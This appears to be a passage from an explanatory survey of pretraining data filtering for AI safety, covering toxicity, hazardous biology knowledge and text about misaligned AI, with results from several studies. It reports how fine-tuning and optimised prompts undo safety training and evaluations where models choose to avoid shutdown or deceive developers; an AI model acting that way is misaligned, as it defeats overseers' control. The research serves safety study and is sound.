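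For example, suppose companies that clean their data thoroughly also do more safety training afterwards. Released models trained on cleaner data would then tend to behave better, but a developer who copied only the cleaning might gain nothing. Removing insults from the data may also make a model less likely to write them but worse at recognising them, and later safety training may depend on that ability.

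In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a case where filtering seems to have made behaviour worse. They rated web documents for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score. They then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data and gave each model the same safety training. Because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training, they next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. They then measured attack success, which is how often the resulting model complied with harmful requests.

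| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All documents, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Documents scored 1–3 added back in rewritten form | 33.6% |
| Also refusals of harmful requests, based on documents scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Also educational text explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Also warning tags on harmful text | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest documents did worse because it had never seen unsafe text and hadn't learned how to respond to it. The smaller variety of documents and chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

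The later improvements come from new text that the developers added to demonstrate or explain the behaviour they wanted, not from selection. The warning tags resemble Korbak and colleagues' bad tags. At each step of generation, the developers could discard the half of the candidate continuations with the highest probability of leading to a tag, as estimated by the model. Adding similar tags only during fine-tuning left attack success at about 30%.

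Immediately after safety training, attack success was close to zero for all the models, and they differed only after the mathematics training. Attack success measures something different from a document's harm score, so the experiment avoids the circularity of Korbak and colleagues' test. *Safety Pretraining* is less clear about side effects. Its introduction mentions a modest drawback from refusing harmless requests, but its results section reports no such drawback.

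### Toxic data that helped later detoxification

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the opposite approach and added toxic text to clean data. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a mix of C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, with the posts making up as much as 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so a shortage of it can't explain the results.

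They expected the extra text to help the model represent toxicity as a separate concept. Models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal activations, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues defined the entanglement of concept i as the largest overlap between its direction vᵢ and any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

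where each v has length 1. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the feature became more common in the training data. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activations detected toxicity slightly but significantly better after training on 4chan.

The next table compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on data that was 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is the score from 0 to 100 that Perspective gives a model's responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless texts about minority groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

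| Later treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

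The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean-data model before treatment, but less toxic after every kind of treatment. Someone who tested only the untreated models would have preferred the clean data. But adding more toxic text didn't always help, because toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan exceeded 10% of the training data.

The advantage is less clear when the two models have similar loss. On a second set of prompts, the clean model with strong steering had a toxicity of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88. The 4chan model with medium steering had a similar trade-off, with a toxicity of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85. The judge was also automatic, and Welbl and colleagues' human ratings are a reason for caution about Perspective's scores for heavily detoxified models. However, Li and colleagues also tested prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, these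 succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model.

### Filtering text about AI

In these experiments the unwanted documents were toxic or harmful. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model misbehave in the same way. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then trained them on 50 billion more. For one model, they used a blocklist that removed about 9% of the documents, and with them most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept every document and added about 1% synthetic text, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

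In the test, each model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned (for example, avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers). The synthetic documents covered scenarios from questions based on articles. The researchers held back a second set of questions, based on textbooks, to see whether the effects carried over to them.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
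|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here, unlike in *Safety Pretraining*, but these results were measured before any safety training. At that stage, a model asked to act as an AI assistant mostly continues the kind of story it has read. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text, and doing both gave about the same result as only adding examples. The textbook result makes it less likely that the model had only learned the answers to particular scenarios. But both sets of questions came from the same language model and had the same two-choice format, so they don't show how the models would act over a long task.

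After identical safety training, the model with well-behaved examples still did best. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with added documents about misaligned AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, although it had made more on the article questions before safety training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target, which is close to Li and colleagues' explanation. However, some other ways of adding such documents left the model more misaligned after safety training.

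The case for keeping and labelling bad text depends on what the developer wants. A model has to learn something about insults to avoid them, but a developer who removes dangerous scientific knowledge may not want the model to learn it at all.

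## Removing a small share of hazardous documents

Quality filters often discard most of a collection and keep its highest-scoring pages. A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, instead removes only the few documents that score highest for hazard. Lowering the threshold makes this filter stricter, because more documents score above it.

The method appeals most to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can often undo safeguards added after training. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

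### Missed pages and lost pages

Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 5,000 hazardous ones. One filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A stricter filter catches 99% and wrongly flags 20%.

| | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 54,500 | 203,950 |
| Harmless documents among them | 49,750 | 199,000 |
| Hazardous share of removed documents | 8.7% | 2.4% |
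| Hazardous documents left | 250 | 50 |
| Most that any kind of page can grow | 1.06 times | 1.26 times |

The first filter discards about ten harmless documents for each hazardous one, mainly because hazardous documents are rare. The stricter filter catches another 200 hazardous documents but discards another 149,250 harmless ones, or about 746 for each additional hazardous one.

These are ordinary classification errors, and the closest Goodhart variant is regressional, since the removed documents are less hazardous on average than their scores suggest. Extremal Goodhart does less damage here than in a quality filter. If the classifier gives an unusual kind of page a hazard score that is far too high, the developer loses those pages, but they can't fill the training set. The p/k cap also means that any kind of page the first filter spares can grow by at most about 6%.

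Nothing similar limits how much a kind of page can shrink. The first filter removes 5.45% of the collection, so any kind of page that makes up less than that could disappear. News reports about epidemics might be one example. A test of general ability would probably not show the loss.

Whether 250 missed documents are too many depends partly on how many hazardous documents contain the same facts. If the filter misses documents independently, a fact that appears in 20 hazardous documents survives in at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the stricter filter, the probability is 18%. A model may need more than one copy to learn the fact. But a larger crawl probably contains more copies, so the same error rates would give less protection.

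### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this kind of filter on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter's first stage searched for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers related to weapons risk. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier scored the remaining documents, and those above a threshold were removed. The whole process took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

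The classifier's threshold strongly affected how much text the pipeline removed. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed 0.94% of documents from the main training data and 2.02% from the final stage of training, which used more scientific text. Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 raised the final-stage share to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing every document that the keyword list flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from the final stage.

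All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones had no less training. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons risk but not itself dangerous. In the "one answer at a time" version, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers take the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. In the next table, all results that involve the classifier use the threshold of 0.0105.

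| Filter, main training | Filter, final stage | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, one answer at a time | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

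Every filter lowered hazardous knowledge considerably, but the stricter keyword-only filter had no clear advantage over the two-stage pipeline. With 868 multiple-choice questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the differences between filters are too small to rank them. Differences in general ability are also hard to interpret. The highest average, 57.9%, comes mostly from a 7-point gain at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing biomedical papers is unlikely to have caused that gain, so some of it is probably variation between training runs.

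WMDP-Bio is also a proxy, and it is easy to game. Three language models that saw only the answer options chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three got right, but the remaining options may still contain clues, which could explain why the filtered models beat chance on the multiple-choice version but scored close to chance when they saw one answer at a time.

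### Harmless pages with hazardous vocabulary

On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But hazardous documents made up about 36% of that test set and are much rarer on the web. If 0.5% of the training documents were hazardous, as in the example of one million documents, at most 6% of the documents the keyword list removed could have been hazardous.

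O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the error rate on the training data itself, but they read some of the removed documents. Pages that mentioned COVID-19 were a common source of mistakes. The two-stage filter removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopaedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament. It also removed a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

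The filter wrongly flags the oil report and the basketball article because they share vocabulary with virology papers. These errors are systematic, like those toxicity filters make on harmless text about minority groups, so a stricter filter could reduce the model's knowledge of the pandemic's social history.

A classifier can also systematically miss hazardous documents. Nearly all the original labelled documents were scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them might not recognize the same knowledge in another form. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added these versions to the classifier's training data.

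### The best classifier made a worse filter

A week after *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared six ways to detect hazardous text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list. Others included fastText, a small fine-tuned language model, and a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, to judge each document. Another method used two models, one of them specialised in harmful material, and flagged text that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did.

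The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on text that language models had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Running Claude on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model and tried combining it with two of the other methods.

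Adding the list of names gave no consistent benefit. Adding Claude's judgements in a second step made the filter worse, and the trained model's accuracy on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones in the test. A developer who chose the filter by F1 score alone would have made a poor choice. The failure resembles extremal Goodhart, because a relation that held for the test documents did not hold for unfamiliar ones.

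With the small model alone, changing the threshold traded hazardous knowledge against useful knowledge. The harmless questions most at risk were about chemistry and biology. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. That removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Each accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on any harmless test at this threshold, although mathematics results were noisy at other thresholds.

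The filtered and unfiltered training sets had the same number of documents, so a shortage of text can't explain the drop. But Chen and colleagues don't report what share of documents the filter removed, which makes it hard to compare their threshold with those in *Deep Ignorance*. They read samples of the flagged documents and found that the classifier had judged them correctly. This check can reveal harmless documents removed by mistake, but not hazardous ones the filter missed.

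### Filtering words instead of documents

A long, otherwise harmless document may contain one hazardous paragraph, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored each token separately. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

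Rathi and Radford tested two methods of token filtering. In the first, the model reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The second also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. They trained 521-million-parameter models with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering.

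The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by 10%, a factor of 7,000 would reduce it by about a third. Even so, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

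Rathi and Radford also measured the harm from classifier errors by flipping labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and a fraction r of its labels are flipped, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping another 10% of its labels would raise the error rate to about 19%. Small initial increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high.

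A stricter threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. If the filter removes nearly all medical text but only most of the other text, a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains. But in these experiments, stricter filters also made predictions worse on every subject, so this remedy requires plenty of compute and harmless text.

Token filtering changes documents, so it could also allow causal Goodhart. Deleting technical terms from a paragraph would lower its hazard score, but the rest of the paragraph might still explain the procedure. Rathi and Radford reduced this risk by labelling whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of only the medical word.

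Token filtering also didn't make later safety training harder, though *Safety Pretraining* might have led a reader to expect that it would. After training to refuse medical questions, the model that had seen placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising an insult is harder because the same words also appear in harmless text.

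O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require specific knowledge.

### What the remaining data can teach

Even if a filter removes every hazardous document, a model could still learn the same knowledge from other documents. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about a subject, while the developer wants to remove whatever makes the model capable in that subject. Some influential passages may not mention the subject. Rathi and Radford also warn that models larger than theirs might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that a filter misses.

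The clearest evidence comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used labels from a biological database to remove viral proteins from the training data, so classifier errors have little effect on their results. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and tested how well each model's ranking of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements.

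| Training data | Gain on viral proteins, smallest to largest model | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| All viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models were trained on no proteins labelled as viral, yet their performance on viral proteins still improved with model size, by 36% of the normal gain. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%, but excludes zero. Something in the other proteins carried over to viral ones. A stricter threshold can't fix this if the remaining data also make the model useful.

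The filter's effect also varied widely between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's increase in loss on viral proteins. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the protection for most other families. The filter had a larger effect on bigger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

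Results differ on how long the protection lasts under further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge. Their filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of training on text related to the removed subject, over ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. They caution that 300 million tokens isn't much training in absolute terms, and they expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that a modest amount of further training on the removed protein families restored nearly all the lost performance in their protein models, even the largest.

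Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They found that one of these, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, made up for some of filtering's limitations.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the hazardous text and trains a model to use hazardous knowledge only when a special marker is present and to refuse otherwise, much like conditional training. This avoids losing useful pages along with dangerous ones, which matters for knowledge that also has medical or scientific uses. But the protection depends on the developer keeping control of the marker.
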